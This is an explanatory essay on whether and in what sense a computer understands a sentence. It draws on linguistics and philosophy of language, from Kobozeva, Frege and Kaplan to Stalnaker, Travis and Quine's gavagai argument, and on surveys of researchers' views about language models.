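# What it would mean for a computer to understand a sentence

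## What is being asked when we ask whether a computer understands a sentence?

Natural language understanding is the part of computer science that deals with getting machines to take in human language and respond suitably. Researchers have worked on it since the mid-twentieth century, and for decades they wrote grammar, vocabulary and facts into their programs by hand. Most systems in use today are language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions. A language model can summarise a newspaper article, translate it and answer questions about it, but people who agree about what the model can do still disagree about whether it understands the article.

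Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question. A sentence has several things to understand in it, and "understand" can refer to an ability, an inner state or an experience. So two people can give opposite answers about the same machine without contradicting each other. Linguists and philosophers worked out many of these distinctions before language models existed, mostly without thinking about computers.

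### Sentences and what people do with them

A sentence is a string of words with a grammatical structure, considered apart from any use of it. An utterance is a sentence that someone speaks or writes to someone on a particular occasion. "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo" is one sentence, but when a pupil writes it in an exam and a guide says it on the battlefield, they produce two utterances. Both express the same proposition, that Napoleon lost the battle, and so does a French speaker's report of the defeat in French. A proposition can be true or false, and it isn't tied to a particular language or wording.

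A related distinction separates meaning from sense. Kobozeva (2000), in the Moscow University textbook *Лингвистическая семантика* (*Linguistic Semantics*), draws it by comparing how Russian speakers use their two everyday words for what an expression conveys. She defines meaning as the information that convention attaches to an expression, and sense as the information that a particular person connects with the expression when producing it or taking it in. In one of her examples, everybody in a dispute over a branch office spoke up for its "independence". The word had the same dictionary meaning for all of them, but the opponents had quite different sets of rights in mind, and so gave it opposite senses.

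(The logician Gottlob Frege used "sense" more narrowly, for the way in which an expression presents what it stands for. That use is marked as his wherever it comes up.)

Listeners need more than convention to understand an utterance. Kobozeva imagines a teacher asking the class where Vasya Ivanov is and being told "He's ill." By its meaning, "where" is a request for a place, and the answer names none, yet everyone in the room takes it as a proper answer. Some linguists would leave such cases to a neighbouring discipline and confine their own to meaning. Kobozeva thinks this restriction was reasonable while the subject was young, and that computers helped to end it because researchers who wanted people to converse with machines in something like ordinary language, or wanted programs to draw conclusions from texts, could not expect to succeed with meaning alone. People who ask whether a computer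 understands a sentence are nearly always asking about an utterance and its sense.

### Three aspects of one utterance

A guide at Waterloo tells visitors that Napoleon lost the battle there. It follows, for instance, that there was a battle and that Napoleon did not win it. The cognitive aspect of an utterance is its propositional content together with what follows from that content.

Suppose one visitor has mixed up the generals and believes that Wellington lost. The guide corrects him by saying, "It was Napoleon who lost at Waterloo." The fact is the same, but the guide now takes it for granted that somebody lost and stresses who it was. The communicative aspect of an utterance is how the speaker arranges and stresses its content.

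Kobozeva tests whether two statements have the same content by checking whether each is true whenever the other is. "I ate a sandwich" and "I ate" can describe the same lunch, but they fail the test because "I ate" is also true of someone who ate only soup. The guide's two remarks pass because nothing that could have happened at Waterloo would make one true and the other false.

The word "communicative" is misleading here because it suggests what the speaker intends to achieve, an ambiguity Kobozeva complains about. She also uses "packaging", a term from the linguist Wallace Chafe, for the different ways a speaker can present the same content to a listener who already knows some of it.

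A further aspect, the pragmatic, covers what a speaker does in saying something, whether asserting, asking or warning, and also what the speaker conveys without putting it into words. Suppose a man who has won every contract he has bid for announces that he will take on a much larger rival without preparing. A friend remarks, "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo." The friend uses the guide's original words and states the same fact, but means it as a warning, and the man has to work out for himself that he may be about to lose. If he replies "Yes, in 1815", he has understood the fact but missed the warning.

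The three aspects can vary separately, up to a point. The guide moved the stress without changing the fact, and the friend used the same words to give a warning. But the warning depends on the fact, because a listener who thinks that Napoleon won at Waterloo won't hear a warning. It also depends a little on the packaging. "It was Napoleon who lost at Waterloo" would make a poor warning, since it sounds like a correction of somebody's history. A computer might in principle manage the cognitive aspect and fail on the pragmatic one, though the reverse is harder to imagine in this example.

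### Where the division comes from

Much of it goes back to Frege, who wanted a logic that would keep only what bears on truth. In his early work he compared the sentences "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea." He held that the difference between them didn't matter for logic, because the same conclusions follow from both.

In his essay "The Thought" (1918), Frege separated three elements of what a sentence conveys. The thought is the part of the content that can be true or false, and Frege also called it the sense of the whole sentence. Force is what a speaker adds to a thought by asserting it or by asking whether it is true, so a statement and the matching yes-or-no question contain the same thought but differ in force. An actor on stage can speak a sentence in the form of an assertion without asserting anything, so grammatical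 form alone does not supply the force. English-speaking philosophers call the third element tone, though Frege spoke of colouring and lighting. The thought is the same whether a speaker calls an animal a horse, a steed or a nag, or joins two clauses with "and" or "but".

Frege's "thought" corresponds fairly well to the cognitive aspect, and his "force" to part of the pragmatic one. His "tone" is more mixed, because he was chiefly interested in setting it aside. It covers differences that don't affect whether a statement is true. Later linguists had reason to study these differences, and much of what they now call "packaging" comes from them.

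Frege also would not call the content of an order a thought, because an order cannot be true or false. Kobozeva goes further and includes orders in a set of eight Russian sentences, among them "Petya is leaving", "Is Petya leaving?" and "Leave, Petya". All of them name a person and connect him with his departure. This shared part is the proposition. The sentences differ in the speaker's relation to it. Someone who says "Petya is leaving" takes this to be true and wants the listener to know it, while someone who asks "Is Petya leaving?" does not know and wants to be told.

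Kobozeva adds that, strictly speaking, "Petya is leaving" expresses no complete proposition until one knows who is speaking, to whom and when. There are many Petyas, and the statement that was true before the train left is false afterwards. A sentence therefore expresses a complete proposition only when it is uttered. The act a speaker performs also depends on the utterance. Kobozeva's example is a sentence about a police officer walking up to a man named Gradusov, which may serve as a report, a description or a warning when someone uses it. Apart from any use, it has only the potential for these.

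*Logical analysis of natural language semantics* (Ostapov, 2013) applies this division to computers. Yuriy Ostapov, of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, was designing a program to represent English sentences in logical form and answer questions about them. He calls the same three aspects cognitive, communicative and pragmatic, and considers only the cognitive one. The engineer who writes such a program and the expert who checks it need something they can agree on, and he thought that two people who share a dictionary, a grammar and a general picture of the world can agree on the facts a statement reports. The Napoleon sentence also comes from Ostapov, though he used it to show how the sense changes with what a reader believes to exist.

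The restriction made the engineering manageable, but it also limits what success would prove. A program could pass every check of this kind and still treat the friend's warning as merely a statement about the past.

Other linguists divide the field differently. Meaning-Text theory, which builds formal models of how speakers get from a content to a text, also works with three aspects. Milićević (2019), in *The Interplay of Propositional and Communicative Information in Sentence Synthesis*, lists them as propositional meaning, communicative organisation and rhetorical intent. Rhetorical intent is a matter of style, which may be neutral, formal, colloquial, ironic or poetic. "Boney got thrashed at Waterloo" reports the same defeat in another style, and one of Milićević's own examples involves a similar choice between "the police" and "the cops". This is close to Frege's tone. The speaker's act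 is not a separate aspect, although one of the theory's communicative categories distinguishes content that a speaker communicates from content that a speaker performs, as in making a promise. The division into cognitive, communicative and pragmatic aspects is only one of several, but it suits questions about computers better because it separates the warning from the style in which someone delivers it.

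### What "understand" can name

We also need to ask what "understand" means. *Some Perspectives on Understanding in Spoken Interaction* (Allwood, 1986) starts with what people can be said to understand. Bill may understand chess without understanding the word "chess", for example if he plays well but speaks no English. He may also understand that it can be cold in Africa without understanding the English sentence that states this. But Allwood finds it hard to see how anyone could understand the word "chess" while understanding nothing about chess. If Allwood is right, nobody can understand a sentence about Waterloo through grammar alone, without some grasp of battles and of losing.

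The word "understanding" may name an ability. A reader who understands that Napoleon lost can put it in other words, say who did not win, and notice when a later paragraph contradicts it. They may also recognise when a friend uses it as a warning. All of this shows in behaviour, so we can give a machine the same tests.

"Understanding" may also mean the inner state that produces the behaviour. Allwood requires that a person connect new information with what he already understands, through relations such as cause and effect, part and whole, or means and end. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who reviewed the debate about language models in 2023, describe understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, where concepts are mental models of things in the world and of oneself. In this sense of the word, behaviour is only indirect evidence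 of understanding, because someone can produce a right answer from memory without such a model, or can have the capacity and fail to show it, as a child may fail a psychological test because a question was confusingly worded.

"State" may not be quite the right word, either, because understanding is sometimes an ongoing activity. Allwood observes that English speakers can say "I am not understanding properly" or tell someone "Please understand what I mean", which would be much harder with "know".

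Finally, the word may refer to an experience, such as what the overconfident man feels when he gets the point of the remark about Napoleon a second late. People know this feeling well, but it is a poor guide to whether someone understands in the other two senses. Allwood notes that "Bill understood the problem, but he was wrong again" sounds odd, because saying that someone understood normally implies that he got it right. Saying that he felt he understood does not imply this.

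Many unqualified statements about machines shift between these uses. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that current models have substantial "functional" understanding in limited domains, shown by multi-step reasoning and systematic generalisation, but lack the "experiential" understanding that people have. These claims are consistent because they concern different kinds of understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* makes a similar point, that a machine may count as understanding on one account but not on another that requires adequate internal models.

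*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues against the assumption that a system's understanding of a subject must sit in one place, support every related capacity and show itself reliably in all of them. Without that assumption, finding a single inner state would not necessarily settle whether a computer understands. Uneven performance would no longer prove that understanding is absent, and good performance on one kind of task would be weaker evidence about other kinds.

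### How opinion divides

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 people who publish research on the computer processing of language, about 5% of those who qualified. The survey ran in May and June 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". For models that also have access to images or other sensory data, 67% agreed. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents apparently believe that a model could gain an understanding from text that no text-only test could measure.

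The researchers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to answer by the definition they thought the field should use. The even split is therefore partly a split over definitions, and the figures don't show how large that part is. The statement is about what some model could do, so agreeing with it did not commit anyone to a view of the models of 2022. The sample also leaned towards the United States. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 61% of them agreed, against 31% in Europe. Most of a more representative group might well have disagreed.

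Mitchell and Krakauer discussed this survey in their review. They suggested that the question may have no single answer and that language models force people to distinguish between kinds of understanding, according to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues asked 303 researchers from several disciplines which items on a list of criteria for intelligence current systems lack (*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, 2025). Only about a third marked understanding. Højer and colleagues read this as a change since 2022, and they may be right, but the questions in the two surveys are hard to compare. Leaving understanding unmarked is also weak evidence that a respondent believes current systems have it, since 47% left embodiment unmarked,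 though a system such as ChatGPT has no body. About 71% denied that current systems are intelligent.

Profession also makes a difference, at least on the related question of whether language models know things. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) found that 11% of the philosophers it surveyed said yes for existing models and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. When asked whether such models could know anything in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes.

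Published opinion since then varies widely. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) defends the claim in his title and quotes as opponents Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who hold that the models manipulate the form of language "with neither understanding nor communicative intent". Chen, Grimm and colleagues are more guarded, writing in *Machine understanding* that the models "appear to possess some understanding of language". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* observes that some people consider the question idle as long as the output is good.

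In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still called the field "deeply divided". They judge the philosophical dispute to be partly about words. They consider the rest a matter for experiment, which can test how robust a model's conceptual structure is when acquired from text, and whether a model does better if it can also act and observe the results.

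## What do context and the reader's knowledge add to the words?

To judge whether "Petya is leaving" is true, a listener must know which Petya the speaker means and when the speaker is talking. Some of this information comes from the context, which is the situation in which somebody speaks or writes and what people have already said there. The rest comes from what the listener already knows. In Kobozeva's account, a listener may have known of a person for years, as most Russians know of Yuri Gagarin, or may see the object in front of him, as when a customer picks up a book and says "I'll take this one". He may also remember it from a moment ago, if the speaker mentioned "a book" and now talks about "that book".

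Context can also settle what kind of claim a speaker is making. A Russian sentence about boys playing at war, one of Kobozeva's examples, could answer a question about what our boys are doing now, what games boys generally like, or what somebody's boys do when she is out. The Russian words and grammar are the same in all three answers.

### Words with a rule for using the context

For some words the listener needs only a simple rule. "I" stands for whoever is speaking, and "today" for the day on which they speak. The American philosopher David Kaplan gave the best-known account of such words in "Demonstratives", which he wrote in 1977 and published in 1989. He distinguishes the content of an utterance, which is roughly the proposition, from its character, which is the rule that leads from a context to a content. Both are functions in the mathematical sense:

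- character: context → content
- content: circumstances → true or false

The context includes who is speaking, when and where. Circumstances are ways things are or might have been. If Vasya says "I am ill today" on Monday and his teacher says the same words an hour later, the character is the same but the contents differ, because one is about Vasya and the other is about the teacher. If Vasya says "I was ill yesterday" on Tuesday, he expresses the same content as he did on Monday, but with a different character.

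The distinction also explains why "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it. The rules for "I", "here" and "now" guarantee that the utterance is true, but the proposition it expresses, that a particular person is in a particular place at a particular time, could have been false.

Understanding such an utterance takes more than getting the content right. Kaplan imagines seeing a man reflected in a window with his trousers apparently on fire. If the man is Kaplan himself, "His trousers are on fire" and "My trousers are on fire" have the same content, but Kaplan would behave very differently depending on which he thought.

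A program can apply the rules for "I" and "today" if it has a record of the speaker and the date. "Petya" is harder because no rule identifies a particular Petya from the time and place of an utterance. Kaplan thought that two people called Petya have different names that happen to sound alike, and that listeners use the context to work out which name they have heard.

### What the parties already take for granted

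Listeners often work this out from the common ground, which is what everyone in a conversation takes for granted and assumes the others take for granted too. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in "Assertion" (1978), represents the common ground as the set of possible situations it doesn't rule out. When someone makes an assertion and the others accept it, they all drop the situations in which it is false. If C is the set before the assertion and p is the set of situations in which the assertion is true, the new set is their overlap, C ∩ p.

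Suppose that two friends at a station don't know whether Petya is leaving or whether the train is late. That gives four possible situations. One friend gets a message and says "Petya is leaving", the other accepts it, and two situations remain. If the first friend then adds that the train is late, only one remains. If the second friend had instead objected to the first statement, saying that Petya was staying, all four situations would still be possible, though both friends would take it for granted that the first had said he was leaving.

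Stalnaker's model also covers a listener who only partly understands. Suppose a speaker says "Petya is leaving", and the listener knows of two Petyas, a schoolboy and a neighbour, but not which one the speaker means. Each Petya may be leaving or staying, and the speaker may mean either one, so there are eight possible situations. The listener can keep the four in which the Petya the speaker means is leaving. In all four, at least one Petya is leaving, so the listener has learned that much. If he then remembers that the speaker has never met the neighbour, he can rule out two more situations, and he knows that the schoolboy is leaving.

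The model works less well for mathematics. "17 times 19 is 323" is true in every possible situation, so accepting it rules none out, yet most people who hear it learn something. Stalnaker suggested that they learn a fact about the words, namely that the sentence expresses a truth. This may be right for someone unsure of the notation, but it's less convincing for someone who reads the sentence easily and has never done the multiplication.

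### Painted leaves

In Kaplan's account, context matters for a fairly short list of words. The philosopher Charles Travis argued that it matters for almost all words. In "Pragmatics" (1997) he describes a woman, Pia, whose Japanese maple has reddish-brown leaves. She paints them green and says, truly, that the leaves are green now. Then a botanist calls, looking for green leaves to study their chemistry. Pia tells her that the leaves on the tree are green, and this time what she says is false. Philosophers often retell the story with a photographer who wants something green for a picture and can use the painted leaves.

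The leaves and the paint are the same in both conversations. Nobody would call "green" ambiguous in the way that "bank" is, and it has no obvious rule like the one for "I". Travis concludes that the meaning of the words does not determine what a speaker says with them, because what counts as green depends on why somebody wants to know.

Hertzberg's *How Do Sentences Do It?* (2007) takes a similar view of whole utterances. His example is "The new refrigerators will be arriving tomorrow." A salesman may say it to a customer, a store manager to the worker who has to clear a space, or a gangster to a subordinate while planning a robbery, and each listener should respond differently. If a stranger says it to you in the street, Hertzberg thinks you don't have even an incomplete piece of information, because you can't tell what she is doing in speaking to you. This last step goes too far, because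 you know that the remark concerns refrigerators and tomorrow, even if you can't act on it. If she then explained that she had mistaken you for the store manager, you could make sense of the remark without hearing it again.

Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore make a comparable reply to Travis in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005). They hold that Pia's words express the same minimal proposition, that the leaves are green, on both occasions, and that only what else she conveys differs. One of their tests for context dependence is whether other people can report an utterance in its own words. Anyone can report either of Pia's remarks by saying "Pia said that the leaves are green," but nobody else can report Vasya's "I am ill" by saying "Vasya said that I am ill." So "green" does not depend on context the way "I" does.

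Other philosophers accept that the proposition changes but give "green" a more complicated rule. Zoltán Szabó, for instance, proposed in 2001 that the word leaves a gap for the part of the object that has to be green. For the photographer that part is the surface, and for the botanist it is the leaf beneath the paint.

In both replies the words have a stable meaning, and Travis's own story seems to depend on one, since the botanist could not have been misled unless she and Pia shared a word for a colour. But the minimal proposition doesn't settle whether painted leaves are green, and Cappelen and Lepore say this isn't a question about language. To tell whether the leaves were worth collecting, the botanist would still have to know about the paint, and Pia about the chemistry.

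### The same words for people who know different things

Ostapov says that a text has one sense for its author and another for its reader because they know different amounts. Kobozeva illustrates this with a sentence from the linguist Yuri Apresyan about a man who swam a hundred metres, front crawl, in 45 seconds. Anyone who knows the language understands the distance, the stroke and the time. Someone who also knows the record tables learns that he set a phenomenal world record. And if selectors are choosing a national team, a slower swimmer may gather that he won't be in it. This last conclusion is close to an implicature, something a speaker conveys beyond the words and leaves the hearer to infer.

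Knowledge can even affect how a reader parses a sentence. Hertzberg discusses the French statesman Turgot's Latin epigram about Benjamin Franklin, *Eripuit fulmen coelo sceptrumque tyrannis*. It means that he snatched lightning from the sky and the sceptre from tyrants. But the grammar also allows it to mean that he snatched both from the sky for the tyrants, or by means of them. A reader who knows about the lightning rod and the American Revolution sees at once which reading is right. Hertzberg infers that grammatical analysis is only an aid, and that we hear the grammar in a remark because we understand it. The example supports only part of this, because knowledge of Franklin picks out one of three readings after the Latin has already excluded many others. The verb is singular, for example, so the tyrants can't have done the snatching.

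In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson measured how much such knowledge contributes. They wrote a passage that begins, "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange items into different groups." It goes on to mention a possible lack of facilities and the danger of doing too much at once. The words are common and the sentences are grammatical, but most people can't say what the passage is about until they learn that it describes washing clothes.

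InThinking, a website for psychology teachers, describes the design. The participants listened to a recording of the passage, knowing that they would have to recall it. One group never learned the topic, another learned it after listening, and the third learned it beforehand from an instruction sheet. Everyone then rated how well they had understood the passage, from 1 to 7, and wrote down what they remembered. Bransford and Johnson divided the passage into 18 ideas and counted how many each person recalled.

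| Group | People | Mean comprehension rating | Mean ideas recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No topic | 17 | 2.29 | 2.82 |
| Topic after listening | 17 | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| Topic before listening | 18 | 4.50 | 5.83 |

The people who knew the topic in advance recalled about twice as much as the others. The topic apparently helped them while they were listening, because people who learned it afterwards did no better than those who never learned it. If knowing the topic had only helped people guess what a text about laundry would say, those who learned it afterwards could have guessed just as well when they came to write. The topic can't have taught people much, since presumably they all knew how to wash clothes, but without it most of them had no reason to apply that knowledge to this passage.

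Bransford and Johnson also tested 50 secondary-school pupils, ten in each group, with a passage about a man who serenades a woman at a high window through a loudspeaker held up by balloons. Pupils who first saw a picture of the scene recalled 8 of the passage's 14 ideas on average. Those who saw a picture of the same objects in a different arrangement recalled 4, hardly more than the 3.6 recalled by pupils who heard the passage once without any picture. So knowing which objects the passage was about helped little without knowing how they were related.

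The groups were small, and the psychologists had made the passages unusually vague. Ordinary texts contain more clues, and a reader who lacks the right background often draws on a different one without noticing. *Background Knowledge and Comprehension* describes an experiment with two ambiguous passages. Physical education students took the first to be about wrestling and the second about playing cards, while music students favoured the other reading of each. However, each group took part during its own kind of class, so the setting, and not only their knowledge, may have influenced how they read the passages.

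In *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension*, black and white American eighth graders read a passage about "sounding", a game of ritual insults played mainly in black communities. The black pupils tended to interpret it as verbal play and the white pupils as physical aggression. The white pupils could make sense of the passage using what they knew about fights, so they had little reason to suspect a mistake, unlike people who read the laundry passage and find it meaningless.

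### Finding the cheapest explanation

Jerry Hobbs, Mark Stickel, Douglas Appelt and Paul Martin proposed in "Interpretation as Abduction" (1993) that a reader gets from what he knows to an interpretation by abduction. They developed this account for a computer program. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it, for example from a wet street to rain. It can go wrong, because someone may have washed the street. Hobbs and colleagues treat the sentence as the observation. The reader tries to prove from what he already knows that what the speaker says is true, and makes assumptions where the proof has gaps. Each assumption carries a penalty, and the best interpretation is the one with the lowest total penalty.

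"Interpretation as Abduction" uses the example "The Boston office called." The listener has to work out which office the speaker means, how it is connected with Boston, and who made the call, since an office can't use a telephone. In the sentence's logical form, a person called, that person has some connection with an office, and the office has some connection with Boston.

Suppose that a listener, Maria, works for the firm. She knows that it has an office in Boston and that Anna works there. She also knows, as general rules, that an office can be connected with a city by being in it, and that a person can be connected with an office by working for it or by owning the building. From these facts and rules Maria can prove everything except that somebody called, so she assumes that. That is the new information, so the method also separates what the speaker is telling her from what the speaker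 expects her to know.

If a rule with weight w leads from P to Q, and c is the cost of assuming Q, then the reader can assume P instead at a cost of w × c. With a weight of 0.9, assuming that an office is in Boston has a slightly lower cost than assuming that it has some unspecified connection with Boston, so the reader prefers the more definite explanation. All the weights in the table are 0.9, and the costs are invented. The call has a low cost because a main verb usually introduces something new. The office has a high cost because "the" suggests that the listener already knows of it.

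| What the listener has to explain | Maria thinks of an employee | Maria thinks of a landlord | A stranger thinks of an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody called | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| There is a particular office | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The office is connected with Boston | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| The caller is connected with the office | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 31 |

Maria concludes that Anna or a colleague called. She has never heard of a landlord and would have to assume that there is one. The stranger reaches roughly the same interpretation but has to assume more, including that the office exists.

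This plausibly explains the laundry passage too. The items, the groups and the facilities would each need a separate assumption, whereas "this is about washing clothes" explains all of them. Hobbs and colleagues' system counts an assumption against an interpretation only once, however many things it explains. Likewise, a reader who knows a lot about wrestling can use that knowledge to explain an ambiguous passage about a man on a mat while assuming little.

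The approach needs a great deal of knowledge in the form of rules, and somebody has to set the costs. Hobbs and colleagues chose theirs largely by judgement. Other researchers later tied the costs to probabilities, so that the lowest-cost interpretation is also the most probable, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities. Finding the lowest-cost proof can also take impractically long when there are many rules. The lowest-cost explanation may also be false. If the landlord did call, Maria's good reasoning from what she knew will lead her to misunderstand.

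### How much a message can tell someone

Readers who bring different knowledge to a message get different amounts of information from it. The engineer Claude Shannon's 1948 theory measures information by how improbable a signal is and deliberately ignores meaning. Carnap and Bar-Hillel, in *Outlines of a Theory of Semantic Information*, instead measured the information in statements. They proposed two measures for a statement with logical probability m. Its content is 1 − m, and its information is −log₂ m bits. A statement with probability ½ therefore has a content of ½ and 1 bit of information. Two independent statements of this kind together have a content of ¾ and 2 bits of information, so only the second measure can be added across independent statements. Carnap and Bar-Hillel meant their theory for an "ideal" receiver, who sees everything that follows logically from a statement.

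The Soviet mathematician Yuli Schreider was interested in less ideal receivers. Braga's *Semantic Theories of Information* summarises the theory Schreider published in 1965. Schreider calls a receiver's stored knowledge a thesaurus, θ. A text T changes the thesaurus, and the size of the change is the amount of information in the text for that receiver, I(θ, T). Two texts are synonymous if they change the thesaurus in the same way. If they change it by the same amount but in different ways, they contain the same amount of information but different information.

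A friend who thought there was an even chance that Petya was leaving, and feels certain after hearing "Petya is leaving", gains one bit of information by Shannon's measure. Petya's wife, who packed his suitcase, gains none, and neither does a tourist who doesn't know the language.

Egorov (2015), in *On the Subjective Aspect of Information and Redundancy*, explains this pattern with a university textbook of higher mathematics. A small child understands none of it and an older schoolchild understands a little. First- and second-year students, its intended readers, get the most from it. Professional mathematicians get less because they already know it all. In Schreider's theory, a reader may have to learn more before getting anything from a message, whereas in Shannon's, knowing more about what is coming can only make a message less informative on average.

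Egorov, a literary scholar, objects to people who apply the curve to poems. The curve would imply that a learned reader is as indifferent to a good poem as to a students' textbook, but Egorov thinks such a reader gets more from the poem because it calls up more associations. He does not blame Schreider, who had scientific information in mind. Braga objects more generally that a message does not lose its meaning when someone repeats it. I(θ, T) can't be a measure of understanding, because it is zero both for a person who understands nothing in the textbook and for the mathematician, who understands it best of all and has nothing left to learn from it.

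A change in what a receiver has stored is not enough for understanding either, since a program that files away every sentence as a string of letters changes with each new one. Schreider required more. In one of his examples, the text "Today a new house was built" changes the receiver's thesaurus only because the receiver can break the text down into being a house, being new, being built and happening today. But he left the rules for this to research on machine translation, and Braga complains that this was the hard part.

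### Can two readers share a sense?

Braga also points out that, on Schreider's theory, two parties can understand each other only if their thesauruses are about equally complex. In the early 1990s, the American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a more serious difficulty for meaning holism, the view that what a person means by an expression depends on its place among everything else the person believes. Since no two people have all the same beliefs, no two people would mean the same thing. Nor could anyone translate a sentence, contradict another person or change their mind, because each of these requires a meaning that stays the same from one language, person or time to another.

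*What Did You Mean by That?* (Rapaport, 2003) defends a holist theory of how computers could think, in which an expression's meaning is its location in a network of all the thinker's other expressions. Rapaport accepts that no two people ever mean quite the same thing, and denies that this is absurd. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who said in 1918 that it would be "absolutely fatal if people meant the same things by their words". Russell's example is "Piccadilly", which means something different to people who have walked along the street than to people who know only that it is an important street in London. Russell argued that if words had to mean the same to both, a traveller could not tell anyone at home what he had seen.

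Rapaport thinks people manage by negotiating. In his view, they almost never understand each other exactly, but they nearly always come close. They can ignore small misunderstandings. When one is large enough to cause trouble, they notice it, ask what the other person meant and adjust. Small children learn their first language partly in this way. Rapaport requires the same of computers. If Cassie uses a word in a way that puzzles Oscar, Oscar has to clear it up by talking to her, not by reprogramming her.

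Fodor and Lepore answer that for two people's meanings to be close, the two must share something, such as a number of beliefs about Piccadilly. But if the meaning of every belief depends on the whole network, they share none of those beliefs either, and "close" has no clear sense. Any words they use to negotiate have the same problem. Rapaport would reply that the conversation only has to make sense to each participant, and that nobody has to compare the networks from outside. That may explain why people feel that they understand each other, but they can feel this even when each is talking about a different Petya.

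Part of the answer probably lies outside the networks. The traveller and his listeners are talking about the same street, and one of them can go and look at it. Such objects play very little part in Rapaport's account, since he holds that each person is directly aware only of an inner representation. Yet in his own example of warning somebody about a large bee, both people can check their words against the bee.

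Fodor and Lepore's argument also needs the premise that sense depends on everything a person knows. The cases in this section support only the weaker claim that it depends on some of what a person knows. Maria's interpretation of "The Boston office called" used two facts about the firm and a few general rules. A colleague who disagrees with her about politics, cooking and Napoleon will interpret it the same way if he knows those facts. A holist can answer that any belief might become relevant, for instance if Maria reads that a storm has cut off Boston's telephones. But that shows only that the sense could come to depend on such a belief. On most days, two colleagues will still understand the message alike.

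Negotiation requires someone to negotiate with, and Turgot can't tell us what he meant about Franklin. A modern reader who chooses the wrong translation has to use other knowledge to discover the mistake.

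## How does the sense depend on what the reader takes to exist?

Two readers can know the same facts about Napoleon's career and still understand "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo" differently, because they disagree about what sort of thing Napoleon is. According to Ostapov, a reader may take the name to mean the historical man, a horse, or, if the reader believes in the migration of souls, somebody living today.

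"Napoleon" could mean the man or the horse, which is an ordinary ambiguity, like that of the two Petyas. A reader in doubt can resolve it by asking "Which Napoleon?", but few would need to, since they know that horses don't command armies.

The same question doesn't help when people disagree about souls. Suppose Claire believes that the emperor's soul now lives in a clerk in Lyon. If someone asks her which Napoleon lost at Waterloo, she says "the emperor", like everybody else. But she also infers that the clerk once lost a battle. Her neighbour Paul thinks that Napoleon's life ended in 1821 and that nobody born later could be him. They disagree about what makes someone the same person, so more detail about the battle won't resolve their disagreement. They have different ontologies, meaning different views about what kinds of things exist and how they are related. Claire's ontology includes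 souls that outlive their bodies.

Paul and Claire seem to understand the same proposition when they read the original sentence, since they would explain it to a child in the same words. Claire merely adds a belief about a clerk. This account works less well for "Napoleon lost at Waterloo and now works in Lyon", which Claire might say seriously. To make sense of it, Paul has to realise that Claire believes in souls that move, rather than look for a second man called Napoleon. He needn't share her belief, just as readers of Homer needn't believe in Athena. Understanding depends mainly on what the reader thinks the speaker takes to exist.

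### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Claire makes it obvious what she takes to exist when she mentions the clerk. But the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued that some differences in what speakers take to exist would never show in anything they say or do. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai." The linguist tries the word on other occasions and finds that people assent to it whenever an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit".

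The linguist can now translate the whole remark as saying that a rabbit is there. But the word might apply to rabbits, to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to attached parts of rabbits. It might even name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Whenever a speaker is looking at one of these, he is looking at the others too.

Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. Pointing twice and asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't settle the matter either, because the linguist first has to translate "the same as". If he decides that the local expression means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a "yes" fits stages and parts as well as whole rabbits. He can adjust his translations of the words for "one", "two" and "another" in a similar way.

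Quine later gave a more general recipe, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains. Let f(x) be everything in the universe except x. Now reinterpret two expressions:

- "Napoleon" names f(Napoleon)
- "lost at Waterloo" is true of f(x) exactly when x lost at Waterloo

The two changes cancel out, so "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" is true in the same circumstances as before, although "Napoleon" now refers to the whole universe except Napoleon. Asking the speaker which he meant doesn't settle the question, because the linguist can reinterpret his answer in the same way.

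Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these things the speaker refers to. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) reports that he expected the linguist to choose "rabbit" in practice, on the principle that a short word probably stands for something that lasts and moves as a whole against its background. But he denied that this choice has an objective basis. He still thought that people communicate. In his view communication succeeds when conversation goes smoothly and people can mostly predict each other's reactions, which doesn't require a fact about reference.

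Critics have tried to find sentences that the strange translations get wrong. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, examines objections by the philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor. Evans asked what "white" would apply to if "rabbit" applied to attached rabbit parts. If it applies to any white thing, then a brown rabbit with a white foot makes "There is a white rabbit" true, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, then no house counts as white. Williams's solution is that "white" applies to a part when the whole it belongs to is white on the outside, and the conversation determines which whole that is.

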